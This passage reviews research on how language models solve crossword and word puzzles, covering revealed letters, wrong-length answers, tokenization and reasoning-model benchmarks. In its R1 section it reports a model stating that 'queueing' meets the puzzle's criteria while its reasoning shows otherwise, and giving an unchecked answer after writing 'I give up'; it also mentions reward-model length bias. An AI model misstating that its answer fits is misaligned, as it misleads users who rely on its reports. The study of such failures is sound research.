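With 25% of the letters revealed, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly ahead of the dictionary search. The search had caught up at 50% and was slightly ahead at 70%. Its score jumped between 25% and 50%, which is where the list of candidates goes from long to short according to the rough formula. The search also could not find 7% of the answers in the second set because they were not in the dictionary.

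The difference in clues slightly favours the search. GPT-4 Turbo scored about five points higher on *Cryptonite* clues than on *Guardian* ones when it had no letters, so the *Cryptonite* clues are probably easier. With only 200 clues per set, the search's scores could also be off by several points either way, so the small lead at 70% may not be real. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo's 76.3% is not much evidence of understanding, because a program with hardly any understanding of the clue did about as well.

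The smaller models, by contrast, scored far below the search. With half the letters revealed, Llama 3 70B solved 20.4% of the cryptic clues, Llama 3 8B 6.3% and Mistral 4.8%. Those letters nearly determined the answer, yet the models still missed most of the clues. The objection about leaked answers is therefore strongest for GPT-4 Turbo, whose high scores need explaining.

Andrews and Witteveen also tested a larger system at the 25% level. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 proposes 20 answers to a clue, and other models try to write out the wordplay for each as a short program that a checker can test. Ordinary code discards each candidate whose length doesn't fit the enumeration and requests another. The researchers used the revealed letters only to remove candidates that conflicted with them.

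Without letters, this system solved 28.0% of the clues in the first set and 32.5% in the second. With a quarter of the letters, it solved 37.0% and 45.5%. The system used the letters only to filter its list of candidates, so none of the 9- and 13-point gains came from a model following a template. GPT-4 Turbo gained 15 points at the same hint level when it had the letters in its prompt. The clues were different, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that filtering candidates could account for most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain at that level. The filtered system could hardly have gained more, since the right answer was among the 20 candidates for only about 45% of clues.

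### Telling a better fit from an easier clue

An invented example is the clue "Stage in a process (4)", with the answer STEP and the pattern `_T_P`. PHASE has the right meaning but five letters. PART has four letters, but they conflict with the T and the P. STOP fits the pattern but has the wrong meaning. Accuracy counts all three as failures, while the length error rate counts only PHASE. To find out whether a model follows the pattern, an experimenter also has to count replies like PART, which have the right length but contradict a revealed letter. Neither Sadallah and colleagues nor Saha and colleagues report that count.

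The most important missing control is a solver that uses only a dictionary. It would list the words that fit each pattern, pick one without looking at the clue, and be scored on the same clues as the language models. Its accuracy at each hint level would show how accurate a solver can be from the letters alone, and a model's lead over it would show how much the clue helped the model. Andrews and Witteveen's search is similar, but it makes some crude use of the clue, so its scores overstate the accuracy possible without it.

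Experiments with hints also need to report the length error rate beside accuracy, as Sadallah and colleagues did. Their figures give some support to the view that revealed letters help a model give an answer of the right length as well as solve the clue. With no letters, only 18% of Mistral's replies had the right length, so at most 18% had the right length and were wrong. With 70% of the letters, 65% had the right length and at most 27% were correct, so at least 38% had the right length and were wrong. Replies of this kind, like STOP or PART, therefore more than doubled. A leaked answer can't explain the increase, since these replies did not contain the answer. This holds whether or not the researchers trimmed the replies before grading them.

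The increase in right-length replies explains only a small part of the rise in accuracy, though. If the length and accuracy figures describe the same text, 7% of right-length replies were correct with no letters revealed and 42% with most letters revealed. If that share had stayed at 7%, the improvement in length would have raised accuracy from 1.3% to about 5%. The remaining 22 points came from right-length replies being correct more often, which is where revealed letters help most.

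Separating the effect of the format from that of the hints also requires testing a template without letters. Sadallah and colleagues included one, and it had no effect on their fine-tuned Mistral. Saha and colleagues appear not to have, since their scores without letters for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo are identical to those from their ordinary prompts, which had the length in brackets and no pattern. The step from no letters to 25% therefore added both the row of underscores and the first letters. The row alone might have helped GPT-4 Turbo a little, as it handled lengths much better than Mistral. Two years later, Saxton-Knight and colleagues gave newer models lengths alone in one prompt and lengths with known letters in another, which at least separates the effect of the letters from that of the length.

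### Letters in a real grid

The objection matters much less to someone who wants a crossword solved, because crossing letters are part of the puzzle. A model that can't use them is a poor solver, no matter how well it interprets clues.

The share of letters that crossings can supply depends on the grid. In the 30 *Times* grids that Chatterjee measured, they supply 56.3% of a word's letters on average and never more than 60%. The 50% level is therefore close to what a *Times* solver has when every crossing answer is filled in, and the 25% level is more like a half-finished puzzle. The 70% level, which produced GPT-4 Turbo's best score, does not occur in such a grid. Andrews and Witteveen also note that the traditional rules for cryptic crosswords would not allow that many letters. Barred grids, which use thick lines instead of black squares, are an exception. In *Mephisto*, the *Sunday Times*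 puzzle with barred grids and obscure vocabulary, crossings supply 79% of the letters.

The letters in the experiments were also more reliable than they are in practice. The researchers took them from the answer key, so they were always correct, and put them at random positions. In a *Times* grid, the letters from crossing answers nearly always fall in every other square, as in `V_R_E`, and one wrong answer puts wrong letters into several other answers.

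Saha and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo under these more realistic conditions, using a method called SweepClip. It first prompts the model for an answer to every clue. It then keeps the largest group of answers that agree where they cross and deletes any that still conflict. Next it prompts the model again for the neighbouring clues, with the letters from the surviving answers filled in, and repeats the cycle up to 30 times or until it has spent 50 cents on the puzzle. All the letters come from the model's own earlier answers, not from the answer key.

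On 100 Monday puzzles from *The New York Times*, which are easier than those later in the week, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy per clue rose from 43.5% to 89.6%, and it completed 48 of the grids without an error. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 22.3% to 59.4%, but it completed none. These gains are as large as those from letters taken from the answer key, although the models had to get enough other answers right first.

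A correct answer in a finished grid doesn't always mean that the model solved the clue. In an American grid, the down answers can fill in an across answer completely, so the model may get it right without having read its clue. The _T_P problem therefore remains, but it no longer matters to the person who wanted the puzzle filled in.

Within the same budget of 50 cents, the method got at least 50% of letters correct in only 12% of cryptic puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo solved too few cryptic clues at the start to provide reliable letters for the rest, and a British grid has fewer crossings, so each answer reveals fewer letters in others. Chatterjee's grid solver started from a much stronger first pass, and its 2026 models got most clues right once three letters were known.

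## Counting letters and choosing a word that fits: GPT-4 Turbo's wrong-length answers

In tests by Saha and colleagues without revealed letters, GPT-4 Turbo gave answers of the wrong length to 26.2% of cryptic clues and 16.9% of straight ones, despite a strict instruction and five solved examples.

| Clues | Correct | Wrong, but the right length | Wrong length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic | 18.7% | 55.1% | 26.2% |
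| Straight | 41.2% | 41.9% | 16.9% |

About 32% of the wrong cryptic answers (26.2 out of 81.3) had the wrong length, compared with 29% of the wrong straight ones. Cryptic answers of the right length were correct only about 25% of the time (18.7 out of 73.8). If a better prompt had made every answer fit, and the newly fitting answers had been correct as often as those that already fitted, accuracy on cryptic clues would have risen from 18.7% to about 25%. The real gain would probably have been smaller, since the clues where the model got the length wrong were probably harder than average.

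GPT-4 Turbo made some use of the stated length, since its error rate was far below the roughly 84% of T5 without enumerations. It is unclear why it followed the limit on most clues but not on a quarter of them.

### How a model learns that "professor" has nine letters

Saha and colleagues suggest that tokens are the cause. Before a prompt reaches the model, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers learned in training. If "professor" is a single token, the model receives one list of numbers and no letters. As in FastText, words with similar uses tend to get similar lists, so the lists for "professor" and "lecturer" may be much alike, although one word has nine letters and the other eight.

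On this account, the model has to learn each word's length as a separate fact, much as it learns the capital of Peru. Saha and colleagues suspect that it learns lengths from text that happens to state them, such as websites that list words by their number of letters and message boards that print a character count beside each reply.

If models pick up lengths this way, they should count the letters of common words better than those of rare words, and real words better than random strings. The researchers tested both predictions by giving eight models strings of lowercase letters and asking how many letters each string contained. They drew 1,000 common words from the top 5,000 in a Google frequency list, 1,000 medium ones from around rank 50,000 and 1,000 rare ones from ranks 95,000 to 100,000. Another 1,000 "vocabulary" words were each a single token for every open model tested. The researchers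 made gibberish of the same lengths by replacing each letter of those words with a random one.

| Model | Common | Medium | Rare | Vocabulary | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 3.8B | 66.9% | 58.8% | 55.7% | 79.4% | 61.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9% | 34.6% | 27.2% | 47.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.7% | 78.1% | 75.2% | 92.6% | 69.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 92.6% | 80.1% |
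| Llama 2 70B | 85.3% | 78.6% | 76.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.5% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.2% | 78.8% | 76.4% | 86.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3% | 94.3% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |

Both predictions held for all eight models, but each result has another possible explanation. Rare words tend to be longer than common ones, and the researchers did not match the three frequency groups for length. The letters in long words are harder to count. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, found that GPT-4o made more mistakes as words grew past ten letters. Gibberish usually breaks into several tokens, so a model has to add up several lengths instead of recalling one.

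GPT-4 Turbo counted the letters correctly in 98.8% of gibberish strings, compared with 92.7% of rare words. Memory alone is a poor explanation for the gibberish score, because no website lists the length of a random string. The model must have had some way of working out a length, perhaps by adding up the lengths of short tokens. Saha and colleagues say that their evidence is not conclusive and that a proper test would have to change the text a model trains on.

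In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) ran tests of that kind on letters rather than lengths. They trained small models from scratch on altered web text. Then they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. The probe scored 66.7% for a model trained on ordinary text, compared with 50% for guessing.

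It still scored 58.2% when every letter in the training text was replaced with a random one. That text contained no words, and so no statements about their length. The remaining knowledge came from the tokenizer, whose rules for joining letters limit which tokens can follow one another. In real text, meaning and grammar also helped, since words with related meanings often share letters. A model can therefore learn something about letters from text that never mentions spelling, though lists of words by length may also help.

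### LECTURER for PROFESSOR

GPT-4 Turbo miscounted the letters in at most 7.3% of the words in any group, but it broke the length limit on 26.2% of cryptic clues. This gap is wide enough to suggest that miscounting was not the main cause of its wrong-length answers, even though crossword answers include phrases, which the counting test left out and which may be harder to count.

The crossword task also reverses the counting test, because the model has to find a word of a given length rather than count the letters in a given word. That means thinking of candidates, counting their letters and rejecting the ones that don't fit. Replies were capped at ten tokens, so GPT-4 Turbo had to do this without writing out any of the steps.

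Saha and colleagues checked how often wrong answers that were close in meaning to the right one, such as LECTURER for PROFESSOR, also had the wrong length. They counted two answers as close if an OpenAI embedding model gave them a similarity of at least 0.5. The length was wrong in 46.4% of these close answers from GPT-4 Turbo and 59.9% of those from Llama 3 70B. They conclude that length is a major obstacle to solving clues.

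The percentages may overstate the obstacle, because the analysis leaves out the correct answers. In an invented example, a model understands 100 clues, answers 70 correctly and gives near-synonyms for the other 30. If 14 of those 30 have the wrong length, the reported figure is 47%, but the model gets the length wrong on only 14% of the clues it understands. Saha and colleagues don't report how many clues their analysis covered, so readers can't make this correction for GPT-4 Turbo.

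The same omission complicates a comparison with all wrong cryptic answers, 32% of which had the wrong length. Near-synonyms seem to have the wrong length more often than other wrong answers, but a word with the right meaning and length is often the correct answer and so isn't counted among them. Measuring by similarity score also counts a plural given for a singular, such as STEPS for STEP, which is as much an error of grammar as of length.

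The near-synonyms show that a model can get close to the right meaning and still give a word of the wrong length. There are four proposed explanations for such errors, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it implies about LECTURER | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden letters | The model had no exact length for the word | Input in single letters |
| Unknown answer | PROFESSOR was never a candidate | Easier clues |
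| Early commitment | The model began the word before settling the rest | Planning before the first token |
| Training for fuller replies | Nothing, as LECTURER is too short | Training on brief answers |

### Letters inside tokens

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested whether four models could spell out single tokens of five letters or more. Given three examples, Llama 3 8B spelled out 94% of them correctly, and the weakest model 59%. These results contradict the simplest form of the first explanation, in which the letters are missing from what the model receives and stay missing.

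They also used probes to find where the spelling came from. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. For three of the four models, a probe on the embedding could identify a token's first letter more than 80% of the time, but it did worse with each later letter. Probes on the upper layers could identify nearly all the letters while the model was spelling, so the models were apparently rebuilding most of the spelling at that point.

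Several results suggest that tokens are not the main cause of counting errors. Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to feed words to open models one letter at a time, and the models counted no better. That test may slightly understate the effect of tokens, because the models had seldom seen text in that form during training. *CharBench* (2025), which uses a large set of letter-level tasks, reports only a weak link between how a tokenizer split a word and how well models counted its letters. The length of the word and the true count mattered more. However, models were worse at locating a letter within a word when the letter was inside a longer token. Tokens may therefore hinder models more in using a revealed letter than in counting.

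Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, point to a subtler version of the hidden-letters explanation. They put a word into a neutral sentence, such as one stating that the word "cat" appears in it, and ran probes on the numbers the model computed at that word. In all 16 open models they tested, the probes predicted the word's first, last and most frequent letters better than simple guesses did. The probes predicted the word's length no better than a program given only the set of letters in the word.

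But when the prompt asked for the length and gave three examples, a probe applied just before the model answered beat that same program by 38 percentage points. The signal arose mainly in the later layers and grew with model size. Models therefore seem to work out a word's length when a prompt asks about the word, and not to have it ready otherwise.

That would explain GPT-4 Turbo's record rather well. The counting test includes the word to measure, while a crossword prompt gives only a length, so nothing in it triggers a count of possible answers such as LECTURER and PROFESSOR. The evidence is indirect, though, because the probes examined words in a prompt rather than words that a model was about to write. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the probes could detect only simple patterns. Sato and Sasano's more flexible probe did about three points better when longer tokens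 were more likely to contain the target letter, which suggests that embeddings carry at least a little information about length.

### Checking one word and searching for another

The closest look at a model fitting a word into a space comes from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line. In a matching prompt, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, so the model writes it on the same line.

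The researchers traced the model's internal steps and found that it adds up the lengths of the tokens on the current line, compares the total with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left, and compares that space with the length of the next word. When they overwrote the running total with a different number, the model broke the line in a different place, which shows that it was using the total.

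They also looked for a more general mechanism that would lower the probability of every word that was too long for the space, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not appear to have one. It checked only the word it had already planned and, if that word was too long, started a new line, which is not possible in a crossword. If GPT-4 Turbo worked in a similar way, it could have measured LECTURER correctly and still had no way to switch to PROFESSOR. This is an inference from a different company's model and a different task, but it matches the contrast between GPT-4 Turbo's counting and its crossword answers.

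A training experiment leads to the same distinction. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to count the words in their own replies. This hardly changed how well the models kept to a requested number of words. On a 100-point test, Qwen 2.5 3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama 3.2 3B from 40.9 to 40.7.

Rewarding the models for replies of the right length worked much better, raising the same two models' scores to 54.1 and 64.0. Training in counting was still useful preparation, since models that had it before the rewards scored about four points higher on average than models that had only the rewards. The targets ran from 10 to 4,000 words, so the task was very different from giving a nine-letter answer. But the result is direct evidence that a model can practise counting without getting better at writing to length.

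Models also encode roughly how long their replies will be. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that simple probes can estimate how many tokens remain in a reply. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scaling a few internal units makes a reply longer or shorter. Both papers concern rough lengths in longer text, which are too coarse to distinguish eight letters from nine.

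GPT-4 Turbo could also reject words for their length when it could write out its working. Saha and colleagues show its working for the clue "Be earlier because of self-esteem", whose answer is FOREGO. It rejected PRECEDE as too long, then PREGO because it has five letters. It answered BEFORE, which has the required six letters but is wrong.

GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.7% of cryptic clues when it answered directly, and 20.9% when the researchers had it reason step by step and took the most common of three answers. The small gain may come as much from the three attempts as from the reasoning, and the researchers do not report how often these answers were the wrong length. Xu and Ma found that reasoning helped more clearly with plain counting. GPT-4o got 92% of word lengths right when it answered directly and all of them when it reasoned first.

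### Clues the model could not solve

A model that can't solve a clue has to guess, and the guess may not fit. This explains most of the difference in length errors between the two kinds of crossword. GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers missed the length about equally often on cryptic clues (32%) and straight clues (29%), but it gave many more wrong answers to the cryptic ones. If only 29% of its wrong cryptic answers had missed the length, its length error rate on cryptic clues would still have been 23.4%. The larger number of wrong answers therefore accounts for about 6.5 points of the 9.3-point difference between the length error rates on cryptic and straight clues.

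Not knowing the answer can't fully explain the wrong-length answers, because a guess can still fit the grid. In the VERNE example, a solver who doesn't know the answer can write WELLS as easily as ASIMOV. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a wrong word of the right length for more than half of the cryptic clues. About a third of its wrong answers had the wrong length, and those still need explaining.

Part of the reason may be that models fail to come up with words they know. Tuck and Verma (2025) tested this in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* with 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles. Players have to find words of at least four letters, using only seven given letters and always including the central one. They ran Qwen3 models of several sizes, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini in 39 configurations.

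None of the models used a forbidden letter in a final answer, but they missed many valid words. GPT-5-mini found 68% of the solutions at best and the largest Qwen3 model 23%. On average, the configurations missed "data" 94% of the time, although 91% of human players found it. They had similar trouble with "papa" and "ammo". These words are common, so they must have been in the models' vocabulary.

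Tuck and Verma conclude that the difficulty is in finding words, not checking them. They suggest, but did not test, that unusual letter patterns make a word less likely to come up when the prompt gives no context for it. Their data are also evidence against tokens as the cause. Longer words were harder for the Qwen3 models to find, but the number of tokens made no difference after controlling for the number of letters.

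A crossword clue helps more than a set of seven letters because it gives the word's meaning. PROFESSOR should be easy to find from a clue about a university teacher. Trouble finding words therefore explains obscure answers better than it explains near-synonyms, where the model had already found roughly the right meaning.

### Starting a word before knowing its end

Language models write from left to right and can't go back to change a token. If a model picks the first token of LECTURER because it is the most likely start, the remaining tokens have to complete that word or produce nonsense. If the word is too short, this may not become clear until the earlier tokens can no longer be changed. The risk is greatest for phrases, where a first word of the wrong length makes the rest of the answer wrong too.

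Whether this happens depends on how far ahead a model plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model must anticipate the noun to choose correctly between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

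The researchers then found internal features that represented "accountant" before the model wrote the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and boosting them fixed many failures in the mid-sized models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports the same kind of influence in 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A large model can therefore have a particular word ready before it begins to write it. GPT-4 Turbo is probably large enough to do the same, so early commitment is unlikely to explain a one-word miss like LECTURER.

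The explanation is more plausible for phrases. When the Qwen3 models wrote rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to lead to it. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), most open models carried information at the end of a line that would have suited a plan for the next rhyme, but they didn't use it when writing, so finding such information with a probe doesn't show that a model is planning. None of these experiments asked for a word of a given length. A simple check would be to compare length error rates for one-word and two-word answers with the same total number of letters.

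### Training on human preferences

The last explanation concerns how developers turn a language model into a chatbot. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), people may associate longer replies with better ones, and the reward model then learns to favour longer replies regardless of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that preferred replies tend to be longer and that training on preferences turns a slight bias towards length into a strong one.

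A chatbot that tends to give longer replies might well answer "Verne, the French author" when the grid has only five squares. This tendency could have contributed to the high length error rates of LLaMA 2 and Mistral, which often kept writing after the answer. It is a poor explanation for the near-synonyms, because LECTURER and NANNA are each one letter shorter than PROFESSOR and GRANNY, and a tendency toward longer replies would have favored the longer words.

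The bias may also be fading. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared reward models on school math problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. An older reward model scored the wordy versions higher, but some of the newest ones had overcorrected and scored them lower. A chatbot trained with one of those might give replies that are too short.

Sorting GPT-4 Turbo's wrong-length answers by how many letters too long or too short they are would test this explanation. If the training made the model wordy, most should be too long, often by a whole word or more. If the model had only a rough idea of each word's length, most should be only one or two letters too long or too short. Saha and colleagues report only the total number of these answers, but they have published the model's raw replies, so anyone could do the count.

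## Reasoning models on radio puzzles and small crosswords

In most of Saha and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo was limited to ten tokens per answer, too few to test one candidate after another. Reasoning models can do this because they write thousands of tokens of working before they reply. Two benchmarks from 2025 show how much this helped an early generation of reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1. Later models have far surpassed these.

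*PhD Knowledge Not Required* (Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningWeekly, a benchmark built from the Sunday Puzzle, a weekly wordplay challenge on the American radio network NPR. In one puzzle, listeners must name a major US city whose ten letters rearrange into two five-letter synonyms. The answer is Sacramento, which gives "scent" and "aroma". The researchers collected thirteen years of puzzles and kept 594 after removing those with many valid answers.

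Each prompt contained only the puzzle text. The scoring program ignored capitals and punctuation and searched the reply for every phrase of the reference answer. This is much looser than exact match. "Verne, the French author" would pass, and so might a reply that listed VERNE among several guesses. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which used 19 new puzzles in the same style, extracted the answer from each reply before matching it, after finding that many models without reasoning listed possibilities at great length.

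| Model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| o1 | 61% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11% |

The two Claude rows give the cleanest comparison, because they show the same model with and without long reasoning. R1 also did far better than V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. Current models still differ widely on puzzles written by people. The nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) scored between 28% and 75% on 255 such puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange.

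### "Queueing" and "penne"

R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the 594 puzzles, or 24%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did so on 18, or 3%. R1 often submitted an answer anyway.

One such puzzle asks for an eight-letter, three-syllable word that is not a plural and has an I in each syllable, but no I sound, long or short. About 500 listeners found the answer, DAIQUIRI. R1 submitted "queueing". Near the end of its reasoning, it had written that it should probably give up and say it didn't know, "but since I need to provide an answer" it would choose "stirrup", "even though it's two syllables", or "queueing", "as a stretch".

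QUEUEING has eight letters and is not a plural, but it has two syllables and only one I, which is pronounced as a short I. R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted eight letters. It named "abseiling" as the likely intended answer but rejected it, apparently because it has nine letters. R1 kept to the required length but broke other requirements. It began its reply by stating that "queueing" fits the criteria and admitted only further down that the answer was a stretch.

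In another puzzle, the solver has to change the middle letter of a two-syllable, five-letter word to the preceding letter of the alphabet to get a three-syllable word. R1 tried CABIN and BREAD in its working, rejected both, and ended with "No. I give up." Its reply then gave the pair "penne" and "penné", which appears nowhere in the working. The pair is also wrong, because changing the middle N of PENNE to M gives PEMNE.

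"Queueing" is a knowing violation in the sense that R1 states the conflict in its working before submitting the word. With "penne", the working contains no check of the word, so there is no evidence that R1 had detected the problem. A check might have caught "penne", but R1 had already checked "queueing" and needed either a better candidate or a way to decline to answer. Wu and colleagues describe both kinds of failure but don't report how many of the 142 cases belong to each.

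R1 was good at checking answers. In 242 cases, the researchers showed it one of its own correct responses and one of its incorrect ones, and it picked the correct one 90% of the time. On 69 puzzles that o1 had solved but R1 never had, R1 picked the correct response 96% of the time. Choosing between two answers is easier than judging one alone, and guessing would score 50%. Still, the results fit Tuck and Verma's conclusion from the Spelling Bee that models have more trouble finding words than checking them.

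R1's accuracy leveled off before 20,000 tokens of reasoning, and beyond a certain length it mostly repeated candidate answers it had already tried. On 50 puzzles it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without finishing. Fresh attempts were more useful than longer ones. R1 solved 62% of the puzzles at least once in ten tries, although picking out the correct answer would still require a reliable way to check it.

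### When the model has to say something

R1 assumed in its reasoning that it had to answer. The prompt included no such requirement, though a puzzle that ends with "What word is it?" does invite an answer. Radio listeners who are stuck can send nothing, and Wu and colleagues note that people rarely submit wrong answers.

A wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so a model has no reason to leave a blank if it has a guess with even a small chance of being right. If R1 had ruled out everything else it could think of, "queueing" may have been its best reply under those rules. For a user, it could be worse than a blank, especially if R1 admits only several lines later that the word doesn't fit.

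Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested models on 444 writing tasks designed so that they couldn't meet every requirement, such as avoiding the letter E while including the word "telephone". When a required word contained a banned letter, models nearly always included the word. Across all the impossible tasks, they met requirements to include certain words 61% of the time, but met those that depend on precise counts only 1% to 3% of the time. This doesn't show that models prefer to give up counts first, because they found the same count requirements hard even in tasks that were possible.

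### A grid made of zeros and ones

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CrossWordBench*, tested more than 20 models on 100 whole crosswords with 7×7 grids and 100 with 14×14 grids. Many of the English clues were cryptic. The answers in the 7×7 grids had two to five letters.

The prompt gives the grid as rows of digits, with 0 for an empty square and 1 for a black one, so a row might read `0 0 0 0 0 1 1`. Each clue comes with its number, its direction and the row and column of its first square, but without an enumeration. The model has to count the zeros before the first 1 to work out that an across answer starting at the left edge of this row has five letters. Saxton-Knight and colleagues later adopted a similar grid format.

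Leng and colleagues scored how many words were correct and how often crossing answers agreed. The second measure, the intersection consistency rate, is

ICR = (number of crossings where both answers have the same letter) / (number of crossings).

Suppose the correct answers VERNE, across, and ROBOT, down, cross at the R. If a model writes WELLS across and ROBOT down, L conflicts with R and the crossing fails. If it writes WELLS and LEMON, the crossing passes although both answers are wrong. The measure doesn't depend on the reference answers, so a grid full of wrong words can score a perfect 1.

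The researchers also counted the wrong-length words in the small grids. The length error rates in the table are those counts divided by the 1,193 words in the puzzles.

| Model | Words correct, 7×7 | Length error rate, 7×7 | Consistency, 7×7 | Consistency, 14×14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 58.7% | 0.5% | 0.891 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64.6% | 2.1% | 0.678 | 0.356 |
| QwQ-32B | 34.7% | 5.4% | 0.518 | 0.189 |
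| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 48.2% | 23.0% | 0.472 | 0.321 |
| GPT-4o | 41.0% | 33.4% | 0.288 | 0.196 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 30.3% | 43.0% | 0.186 | 0.145 |

The top three are reasoning models, and they almost never gave answers of the wrong length. GPT-4o did so for a third of the words. The researchers used a program to extract each answer from the reply before measuring it, so extra text in the reply doesn't explain these errors.

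Most of R1's gain in accuracy over V3 seems to have come from giving more answers of the right length. The share of answers with the right length rose from 57% to 98%, and the share of right-length answers that were correct rose from about 53% to 66%. Improving length alone would have raised accuracy from 30% to about 52%, roughly two-thirds of the actual gain. This estimate is rough, partly because the study averages accuracy over puzzles but counts length errors over words. It also assumes that the additional right-length answers would have been correct as often as those that already fit.

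Leng and colleagues also report that GPT-4o wrote 183 words that were too long and 216 that were too short, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote 74 that were too long and 200 that were too short. A tendency to give fuller replies would not produce this pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 545 that were too long and only 88 that were too short, but in a grid with spaces of two to five letters, a model that ignored the length would also write mostly words that were too long.

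### More words right, fewer crossings that agree

R1 solved more words than o3-mini in the small grids, 64.6% compared with 58.7%, but its answers agreed much less often where they crossed. The lead in words is only about twice its margin of error, while the gap in consistency is far too large to be due to chance. In the benchmark's Chinese puzzles, R1 again got more words right, 91% compared with 77%, but was less consistent, at 0.898 compared with 0.953. Both of these differences were clear. On two easier English sets, o3-mini was slightly ahead in words and clearly ahead in consistency.

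To reach 0.891, o3-mini must have filled many spaces with wrong words that agreed with their neighbors. About 490 of its words in the small grids were wrong, but only six of those had the wrong length, so nearly all its mistakes were like WELLS, a wrong word of the right length. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the same pattern with lower scores. It solved fewer words than GPT-4o, but its answers had the right length far more often and agreed at nearly twice as many crossings. Reasoning seems to have helped these models meet the constraints even when they didn't know the answers. Newer models show a milder version of this in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), where presenting the clues as a crossword raised consistency by seven points but hardly changed agreement with the reference answers.

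Leng and colleagues also tested whether crossing letters helped. They sorted the words in the 7×7 grids into three groups by how many of their letters crossed another answer, but did not reveal any letters. The reasoning models solved more of the words with more crossings, and the other models did not. If those words had been easier, both kinds of model should have done better on them. The reasoning models therefore probably used letters from their own earlier answers, as a person does, and those letters could be wrong.

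o3-mini also solved more words when it reasoned for longer. With low reasoning effort, it wrote about 4,800 tokens per small puzzle and solved 29.5% of the words, fewer than GPT-4o. With medium effort, it wrote about 23,700 tokens and solved 53.4%. With high effort, it wrote about 49,900 tokens and solved 58.7%, but chance could explain that last gain.

In a follow-up prompt, the researchers told the models that their solution contained mistakes and asked them to list every crossing, find the conflicts and correct them. Neither the reasoning models nor the others improved noticeably. This may be because a conflict found while solving can guide the search for the next word, while correcting a finished grid may require several new words at once. The study did not test this explanation.

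Consistency fell sharply in the larger grids, to 0.512 for o3-mini. These puzzles have about 35 words each instead of 12, so changing one answer can affect many others. *LR²Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in 150 crosswords from the *Los Angeles Times* and the website Vulture.

| Model | 5×5: words correct | 5×5: grids completed | 10×10: words correct | 15×15: words correct |
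|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.1% | 74% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.2% | 50% | 78.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 4% | 74.1% | 41.7% |

No model completed a 10×10 or 15×15 grid without an error. GPT-4o got almost as many words right as R1 in the 10×10 grids, which suggests that knowledge of the clues mattered more there than long reasoning.

### Stopping early on cryptograms

*LR²Bench* has 850 puzzles of six kinds, and cryptograms were among the hardest. A cryptogram is a quotation in which every letter stands for a different one, so each coded word has the same length as the real word. Chen and colleagues read 50 replies from R1 and 50 from an early version of QwQ-32B. R1 stopped decoding and settled for a best guess in 39 of its replies. QwQ gave up after decoding only part of the text in 26 replies and ran out of space before finishing in another 15.

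R1's answer "queueing" had the right length but failed other requirements, while its guess at a coded quotation by Charles Baudelaire failed on length too. The quotation has 17 words, and the first two have two letters each. In its working, R1 rejected the ten-letter "corruption" for one coded word because that word has eleven letters. Later it cited the time spent and "the need to provide an answer", and submitted "The beautiful is the shadow of the true", which has eight words and begins with a three-letter one. In the actual quotation, Baudelaire complains that people have forgotten the right to contradict oneself.

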